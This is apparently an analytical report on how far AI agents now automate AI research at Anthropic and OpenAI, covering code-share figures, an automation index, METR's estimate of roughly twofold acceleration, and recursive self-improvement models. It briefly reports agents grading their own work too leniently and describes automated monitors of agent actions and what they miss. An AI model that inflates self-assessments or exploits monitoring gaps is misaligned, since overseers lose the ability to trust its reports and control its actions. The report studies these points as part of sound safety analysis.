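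If these two figures measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. But they may measure different things, because a few engineers who each run many agents can raise an average far above the typical engineer's output. Business Today reports that managers and other staff outside engineering also write more code than before. If Anthropic divides everyone's code by the number of engineers, the code from other staff inflates the result.

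The 45x figure also makes the 90% figure harder to interpret. If exactly 10% of today's code came from people, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is implausible for people who increasingly direct and review Claude's work. Either Claude's share of the lines is well above 90%, or a contribution isn't a line, or much of the remainder is code that other programs generate automatically. Conversely, engineers could be writing exactly as much by hand as in 2024, and Claude's share would still be about 98%. So the two figures together don't even establish that Claude has replaced any handwritten code. (It almost certainly has. One employee said in May that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.)

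Anthropic said in June that the 8x figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The same objection applies to the 45x figure, which Anthropic published later.

Some evidence suggests that the extra code isn't simply junk. In an October 2026 report on its workforce, Anthropic tracked 192 engineers who had started using coding agents. They made five times as many commits, or saved sets of changes, as six months earlier, and the share of their code that was later deleted or reversed did not rise, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 报告：AI 工时已是人类 6 倍*. This is better evidence than a count of lines, though useless code can also survive because nobody bothers to delete it. Anthropic concedes that more code doesn't guarantee better quality or more business value, as Инк reports.

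Code output has surged outside AI research too. GitHub, the website that hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 it was on pace for about 14 billion a year.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a more direct attempt to measure how much of the work AI does. It uses Epoch AI's six-point scale to rate tasks by how the company's staff and Claude divide the work. The table combines the scale's wording with the results for August 2026 that Mint reports.

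| Rating | What the AI does | What people do | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL1 | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before | |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything | |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the parts together | Over 64% |
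| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing | None |

Anthropic published only three of these results: 26% at AL4, more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. The other shares follow by subtraction. The AL4 share had been under 1% in February.

Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, to produce the ratings. A rater who reads only these records could overestimate the AI's part, because an agent can write pages about a routine job, while researchers who settle a question at a whiteboard leave little record of it. The rater could also underestimate the AI's part, because staff may not mention agent work that went smoothly.

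Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The agents in Lee and colleagues' study were often too lenient when they checked their own work, so the risk is real. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is also vague. At both levels Claude does a large part of the task and a person corrects it, and the levels differ mainly in how closely the person directs the work. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective". Since over 64% of the work is at AL3, a slightly more generous rater could raise the 26% figure a lot.

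The rise from under 1% to 26% is more trustworthy than the 26% figure, if the same model rated both months with the same instructions. A constant bias would affect both figures, and only a very large one could produce the whole increase. Anthropic could test for bias by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. The outside evaluators it plans to embed in the company would be well placed to do this, since Ghaffary reports that Anthropic will give them access comparable to its employees'.

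The zero at AL5 depends partly on a strict definition. Epoch AI requires only that the AI do a given task from end to end with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, also requires the AI to identify the problem, decide what to do about it and put the solution into use. Some narrow tasks that Claude already does alone might therefore count as autonomous under Epoch AI's definition but not Anthropic's.

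At AL4, a person "supervises", but this can't mean watching every step. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, including sales and finance staff, so there were more than five agents per employee. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent takes it, and another system reviews the records afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. Both look for dangerous behaviour, so they would probably miss a badly designed experiment, and a person would still have to notice that the result is worthless.

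### Agents' hours and spending

According to Anthropic's workforce report, by August the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. However, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, agents actively work about 1.2 hours for every human hour.

The waiting suggests that agents often can't make the next decision well, because an agent that could would seldom need to stop and ask. Supervision also takes up a growing part of people's time. Setting up, directing and checking AI systems accounted for 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. IT之家 reports that even an employee in a non-technical job could spend half the working week just reading everything their agents write.

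Spending shows how heavily the companies use AI, but not what that use produces. Valued at customer prices, Anthropic's internal Claude use first exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock awards, in April 2026. By September, the value of that use was more than 250 times its January level. Even code volume, the most favorable measure of output, rose only about 45-fold over a longer period, starting in 2024. Much of the additional use must therefore have gone into something other than more code, such as experiments, longer reasoning or failed attempts.

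### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. This claim is also based mostly on how its staff use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked.

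eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the necessary correction: the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A researcher who leaves three agents running for eight hours each adds three agent-workdays, whether the agents find something useful or try the same bad idea all day.

OpenAI offers several other kinds of evidence:

- Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that the computing power available to its researchers has also grown a lot since 2025, and this alone would allow more experiments.
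- An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, for both short and long tasks.
- Researchers now ask their colleagues for less technical help. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

The decline in requests for help is the most convincing of these, although it is partly anecdotal. Nobody was trying to reduce the number of requests, and people presumably stop asking colleagues only when they get good enough answers elsewhere. The decline shows that agents are good at fixing problems with research software, which is a useful but small part of research.

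The success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which probably leaves out much of the open-ended work, where nobody can tell for a long time whether an idea was good. People stepped in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI's count doesn't separate a brief clarification from a rescue, so the agents may need a little guidance or a lot. These tasks are also shorter than the ones lasting "a few days" in OpenAI's definition. The company announced that it had reached its goal "according to our measurements", but didn't name a success rate that the system had to achieve on multi-day tasks.

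High-level planning makes up very little of the agents' output. This fits the view that people still make the plans, but it is weak evidence because plans are short. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Even if agents made every important decision at OpenAI, planning would be a small part of what they write.

### A project in which AI writes 90% of the code

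These measures can all be high even when people make every decision about what to build. In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a new way of filtering training text makes a small language model better at arithmetic. An agent writes 9,000 of the project's 10,000 lines of code. Without AI, the project would have taken her 80 hours.

| Phase | Who does what | Rating | Hours before AI |
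|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | She picks the question, and later decides whether to continue | AL0 | 4 |
| Design | She chooses the filter and the comparison, and the agent polishes her notes | AL1 | 8 |
| Build | The agent writes most of the code from a short request, and she approves it | AL4 | 40 |
| Run | The agent starts the training runs and repairs crashes, and she approves the repairs | AL4 | 16 |
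| Analyze | The agent makes the charts she asks for, and she decides what they mean | AL3 | 8 |
| Communicate | The agent drafts the report section by section to her outline | AL3 | 4 |

The AI leads two of the six phases, which is 33% of the work if each phase counts equally. If phases are weighted by the hours they used to take, its share is 70% (56 of 80 hours). The weighting alone more than doubles the AI's share in this example, and neither Mint nor Business Today explains how Anthropic weighted the tasks in its index.

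Suppose the filter raises the model's arithmetic score by six points. The researcher recognises one of the test questions in the filtered text and asks the agent to look for more. It finds hundreds within minutes. The improvement came from contamination, so she drops the filter. If she hadn't been suspicious, the project would have ended with a false result, even though its 10,000 lines of code worked.

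If the agent had become suspicious and dropped the filter on its own, it would have done the most important research in the project, but its share of the code would still be 90%. A careful rater would give it more credit for analysing and deciding, but those phases took only 12 of the 80 hours. An average weighted by hours is therefore a poor way to detect whether AI has taken over the judgement.

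At Anthropic, Claude makes some of the decisions that the researcher in the example kept for herself, mostly about how to reach a goal and much less often about which goal to pursue. Anthropic says that in engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. On the company's most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged each session and counted it as successful only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections.

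### Which level of claim the evidence reaches

There is strong evidence that AI systems carry out specified tasks in AI development, which is level 2 of the five levels of claim. Both companies report this, their staff have changed their daily habits accordingly, and benchmark results, such as those on Anthropic's training-code task, also support this.

There is good evidence that some tasks at Anthropic have reached level 3, where AI leads under supervision. Claude's diagnosis of the crashing training jobs is a clear case, and the rise in the index suggests that such cases have become much more common. But Anthropic's own models do the rating, so it is uncertain whether these cases make up 15% or 40% of the work. The 26% figure also includes engineering, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without leading much of the research. OpenAI's evidence mostly supports level 2.

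No published measure puts AI at level 4, where it finds the problem and does all the work alone. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so it has a commercial reason to make Claude look capable. That makes its statement that Claude is not fully autonomous in any measured area more credible than its higher figures. METR's outside study of the company also found that people were still in control.

A future reading of zero at AL5 will be harder to interpret, because Anthropic may keep people in charge of work that Claude could do alone. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. The index measures how much work Anthropic delegates, which can be less than Claude is able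 to do or more than it does well.

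## Has AI's part in the work made AI progress faster?

AI agents can take over much of the work of building new models without making it proportionally faster. Part of the work stays as slow as before, and some of the extra output has little value. Research also needs computing power, which faster coding doesn't provide.

### The slow part sets the limit

Amdahl's law describes how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. Computer engineers use it to predict what they gain by speeding up one part of a program. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

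speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of a 100-hour job becomes 10 times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same. The job then takes 28 hours, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, 20 hours would remain, so the job could never become more than 5 times faster.

| Share of the work that speeds up | If it becomes 10 times faster | If it becomes 100 times faster | Limit |
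|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 16.8x | 20x |

In the invented project about filtering training text, the AI led 56 of the 80 hours. If it did that part ten times faster, the project would take about 30 hours. So a project in which AI writes 90% of the code might become only 2.7 times faster. But the maximum possible speed-up doubles when AI's share of the original hours rises from 90% to 95%, so a modest speed-up today is poor evidence about what will happen if AI takes over the last few tasks.

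The law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same amounts, but in practice they do more of a task when it takes less time. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The additional experiments have some value, but researchers were presumably already running the most promising experiments, so ten times as many won't produce ten times as many findings.

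### From more code to faster research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to allow for such changes in what people do. He started from Anthropic's figure of 8 times as much code per person per day and treated a researcher's output as a product of two things:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is 0.5 and the other work doesn't change, 8 times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 (√8) times as productive.

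In this model, Kwa's result depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of thinking and writing. If it mostly can't, researchers would code for only 17% of their time and would have to code 23 times as fast to reach the eightfold total. The result is then 2.75x. If code can almost fully replace thinking and writing, they would code for 95% of their time at about four times the old speed, and the result is 3.07x.

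The value of each line matters more. In an early METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, real code output rose about 4.4-fold. With that figure, a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code gives 1.8x to 2.1x. Some of the extra code is also barely useful, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone.

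A company's research speeds up by less than its researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa borrows an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If researchers were 2.83 times as productive but had the same amount of compute, research would run about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double its speed.

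These results depend on rough assumptions, especially that half of the time is spent coding and the values of the two exponents. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The formula also implies that the 45-fold rise in code in Anthropic's stock-market filing would make researchers nearly 7 times as productive, which is implausible. More likely, the newer count includes a lot of code that is worth less per line. At 45x, unlike at 8x, Kwa's result would also depend heavily on whether code can replace other work.

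### What staff report and what trials found

Anthropic's staff report larger gains than Kwa's model gives. In a March 2026 survey, their median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

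The 12x figure is hard to take literally. By Amdahl's law, a fixed job can go 12 times faster only if the part that AI doesn't speed up took at most a twelfth of the original time, or about 8%. That seems unlikely when people still set the goals, direct the agents and judge the results. Staff may be counting all the extra things they now produce, regardless of their value.

The October figure also comes from informal Slack polls where people voted with emoji reactions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers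 about productivity are hard to get.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even the March figure implies that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI at all if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, four times as fast. Greenblatt considers a gain that large very unlikely. By his formula, it would make research about 2.1 times as fast without extra compute, and a true 12x gain would make it 3.9 times as fast.

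Controlled trials are a better way to measure productivity, but the best-known one is out of date. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task that a group of open-source developers worked on. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is poor evidence about today's agents. The trial is still evidence that people misjudge their own speed, in this case by a factor of roughly 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their 4x estimate would fall to about 2.7x, close to Kwa's figure. However, some of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI, so Anthropic's more experienced staff may have overestimated by less.

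METR could not simply repeat the trial with better models, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Kwa treats their reluctance as a sign that the benefit is large. He also suggests that developers may refuse to give up AI because it makes coding more fun, so their reluctance is weaker evidence than a trial. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers reported that AI made them about twice as productive.

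### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes a more direct approach, comparing how fast Anthropic's models are improving with how fast they improved in an earlier period. The ratio of the two rates is the *acceleration factor*.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. thezvi, who quotes METR at length, adds that the data also covered the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and which staff members it credited with progress. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

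METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A *capability index* gives each model a single score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. In a common form of such an index, each model has an ability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and the expected benchmark score is:

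score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A program finds the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even when no single benchmark suits both. If the old model took easy and medium tests and the new one took medium and hard tests, the medium tests put both models on the same scale.

METR estimated how fast AECI scores had risen since October 2025 and divided that by the earlier rate. It included three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October 2026. With public models alone, thezvi says, one could argue that there had been a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible.

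| METR's estimate | Acceleration factor | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | Uncertainty in each model's score, at 95% confidence |
| Same data, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x | Mainly assumptions about how difficult the tasks are |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | No range given |
| Overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x to 3x) | Figures that would not surprise METR, given all the evidence |

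A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of method. Most of the alternative methods fit the data about as well, according to Brinsa, and their lowest estimates show hardly any acceleration.

METR's overall judgement also draws on interviews and on evidence that it could not publish. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the assessment agreed with the judgement. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, METR had not expected a marked acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing amounts of compute. The finding is somewhat more credible because METR changed its mind after seeing the internal data.

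### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing quickly before October 2025. If scores rise by a fixed amount each time compute triples, and compute triples every year both before and after that date, scores rise by the same amount every year. Steady growth in compute can therefore explain the earlier rate of progress, but explaining the increase would require compute to have started growing faster.

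METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and other causes account for the rest of the increase to 1.9 times. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on a figure. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

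*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli looks at a different kind of compute, which researchers use to try out ideas, and argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more of it as AI made its researchers more productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI doubled the effective amount of labour and the company doubled its research compute to match, research would run twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, so AI would directly account for only 46% of the extra speed.

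The right way to count depends on the purpose. If Anthropic would not have bought the extra compute without AI, AI is also indirectly responsible for what that compute added. Tadepalli's split is more useful for deciding what to regulate, and he concludes that it favours limits on research compute. But an incentive to buy compute is weaker evidence than figures for how much Anthropic used.

Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

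Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR reached a conclusion about it.

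### A speed measured with benchmarks

The 1.9x acceleration factor depends on benchmark scores, so the doubts about benchmarks apply to it too. But it compares two growth rates, so a fault that raises all scores by the same amount wouldn't change it. If leaked answers added three index points to every Claude model's score, the growth rate would be the same as without the leaks. A fault could create a false acceleration only if its effect on scores grew faster after October 2025 than before.

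Training on tasks that a program can score is the most likely source of such a distortion. If Anthropic did far more of this training after October 2025, its models could have improved much faster on benchmarks than on less clear-cut work. METR says the index's focus on easily checked tasks may have led it to overestimate the acceleration. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index may also rely heavily on agentic coding tasks, which a program can usually score.

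Saturation is a separate problem because a few faulty answer keys could hide a large gain in ability near the top of the scale. In the index formula with *a* = 1, a rise from 50% to 67% adds about 0.7 to a model's ability, and so does a rise from 96% to 98%. On GPQA Diamond, the second rise takes only four more correct answers. The index combines many benchmarks, which limits the effect of one bad test, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

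The index also has no natural unit, so ten points at the top may represent more or less progress than ten at the bottom. The estimate of "twice as fast" therefore depends on assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and different assumptions can lower it to 1.1x or raise it to 2.9x.

METR's result for all developers' models, 1.4x, makes a large general acceleration look less likely. METR offers two explanations for why it is lower than the 1.9x figure for Anthropic. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that Anthropic's true acceleration is below 1.9x. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are misleading. METR also says that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

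Progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures, including its own capability index. The best fit used separate trends for models that reason at length before answering and models that don't, and the trend for the reasoning models was about two to three times as steep. A new way of building models can therefore have an effect as large as the one METR found. Reasoning models don't directly explain METR's result, though, because they already existed in much of its earlier period.

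METR also gives reasons why it may instead have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, and the index has at times understated how much a new model could do in the real world.

The measurement isn't strictly circular, because a benchmark that can't measure research ability can still show that Anthropic is getting better at the benchmark's tasks, and doing so faster. But it doesn't show that the models' research judgement has improved at the same pace. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research taste, for instance, showed no recent acceleration in the quality of the models' final results.

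### What Anthropic reported about its own speed

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a lasting doubling of its progress, and that most of the gain was in engineering, not research judgement. By August, it wrote in its public risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

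The private version of the August report was less reassuring, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was an acceleration factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

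Anthropic's later figures were higher than its spring statement suggested. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to thezvi, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x. METR's 1.9x is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. People who rely on system cards can therefore miss how unreleased models are affecting the trend.

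The exact number matters because Anthropic uses AI doubling the company's rate of progress as a safety threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on both the total speedup and the share of the extra speed due to AI, and the 80% figure for that share is uncertain. If 80% is right, a total of 1.9x means AI alone would give about 1.7x, which is below the threshold. With a total of 3x, AI alone would give 2.6x, which is well above it.

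In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish has promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis.

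### When faster progress would sustain itself

Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. Otherwise, a company can double its pace once and then stay at the new speed or slow down. In July 2026, METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models when this feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration.

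A simple version of the condition compares two effects of making AI twice as good. Better AI speeds up research by some factor *m*. But the easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling takes *d* times as much research. With nothing else changing:

time to the next doubling = time to the last doubling × d/m

Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if *m* is greater than *d*. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, *m* is 1.5 and *d* is 1.2. The next doublings take 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1. If *d* is 1.875 instead, they take 15 months, then 18.8. AI speeds up research by the same factor in both cases, but in the second case the difficulty of the problems grows by a larger factor.

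Because research also depends on compute, *m* is smaller than it might seem. If AI that is twice as good doubles the effective amount of labour while compute stays fixed, Greenblatt's formula gives an *m* of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Progress would then sustain itself only if the next doubling took less than 1.46 times as much research as the last.

However, Kwa says that compute is tripling every year. By the same formula, that multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year, even without better AI. Progress can therefore keep accelerating for years even though *m* is smaller than *d*, as long as companies keep adding compute at this pace. This acceleration would fade when money, chips or electricity ran short.

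We can't use METR's 1.9x to distinguish these cases, because it measures a change in speed over one year, not whether each doubling makes the next one easier. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. That is some evidence that *d* is not very large. But METR isn't confident in its conclusion, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

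Amdahl's law also limits the feedback while people still have to do part of the research. If AI never takes over the 20% of the work that requires the most judgement, and people do that part no faster than before, labour can't become more than 5 times as productive, however good AI gets at the other 80%. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then be at most about 2.4 times as fast with the same compute.

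## What do these results imply for forecasts of automated research?

Forecasters disagree about when AI systems will be able to take over AI research, partly because they disagree about how much each kind of result should count. A high test score, an accepted paper and METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before can each change a forecast by a different amount.

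### How far should one result move a forecast?

A result supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second, and it determines how far to move:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

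Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new system can do open-ended research, and it then scores 95% on an expert test. You would expect a score that high with probability 0.95 if the system can do research and 0.80 if it can't, because earlier models did well on such tests though they couldn't do research. The result multiplies your odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. This raises them from 0.25 to 0.30, which is a probability of about 23%.

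Suppose instead that the system takes part in a shadow evaluation, and the researchers who wrote the unpublished paper would accept its work. You might give this a probability of 0.50 if the system can do research and 0.05 if it can't. The ratio is 10, so your 20% becomes 71%.

| Result | Probability if it can do research | Probability if it can't | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
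| Scores 95% or more | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
| Scores less than 95% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Paper accepted | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| Paper rejected | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 12% |

Failing the expert test is fairly good evidence that a system can't do research, but passing it is poor evidence that the system can. For the shadow evaluation, a pass is fairly good evidence of ability, while a failure is poor evidence of inability because even a capable system fails half the time.

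All these probabilities are invented, and several things would change them:

- **Leaked answers** help a system that can't do research. If they raise its chance of a high score from 0.80 to 0.90, the score moves you only to 21%. A new, private test in an unfamiliar format might lower that chance to 0.40, and a high score would then move you to 37%.
- **Selective reporting** weakens an accepted paper. If a developer enters ten papers and announces only a success, the ratio falls from 10 to about 2.5, and you end up at 38%.
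- **Human help** also raises the chance that a weak system's paper gets in.
- **Overlapping evidence** counts for less than it seems to. Ten high scores with a ratio of 1.19 each would together move you to 58% if they were independent. They aren't, because a model that does well on one expert test usually does well on the others.

Likewise, a result is a reason to forecast an earlier date for automated research only if it is more likely in a world where automated research comes early than in one where it comes late.

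### Benchmarks and gaps

The best-known attempt to forecast a date from a benchmark is part of AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a *superhuman coder*, a system that could do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could also use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies of the system for each of its engineers. The definition doesn't require the system to come up with ideas or decide which to pursue, though Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first such system would be at least as good at this as a typical researcher at a leading company.

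One of their two methods, "benchmarks and gaps", has three steps.

The first step is to predict when AI systems will saturate RE-Bench, a set of scored AI research and development tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks and set saturation at an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach in eight hours. The median person scored 0.66 in that time, and the best AI system scored about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, and the curve reaches 1.5 in 2026.

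The second step is to list what a system that saturates RE-Bench would still lack and estimate how long each gap would take to close. The table gives each forecaster's median, in months of progress at the 2024 rate. The figures for FutureSearch, a forecasting company, combine two forecasters' estimates.

| What the system must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
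| Complete month-long projects with clear feedback | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handle codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Manage several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work on an AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
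| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The third step allows for AI speeding up its own development along the way. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make progress in algorithms 8.5 times as fast, and that algorithms account for half of all AI progress. By a rough calculation, this cuts his 42.5 months to about 21, so the assumed speed-up affects the forecast as much as all the gaps combined.

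The method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. A month later Lifland revised the model after outside criticism, mainly to allow for diminishing returns to research, and his median moved to March 2030. His 80% interval ran from February 2026 to 2095, so the method barely narrows down the date.

### How the assumptions have held up

The RE-Bench prediction is hard to check because companies often leave the benchmark out of their reports on new models. The gaps are easier to compare with later evidence, especially the gap involving vague tasks without ready-made tests.

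Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, the horizon is two or three times *shorter* than on METR's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of four represents 8 months of progress and a factor of 20 represents about 17. The second figure is much closer to FutureSearch's 18 months for the feedback gap than to Lifland's 6. (The comparison is loose, because a difference in horizons isn't quite the same thing as Lifland and Jurkovic's milestone.)

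OpenAI's internal data show a similar pattern. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 29% of those that involved building environments to train and test models.

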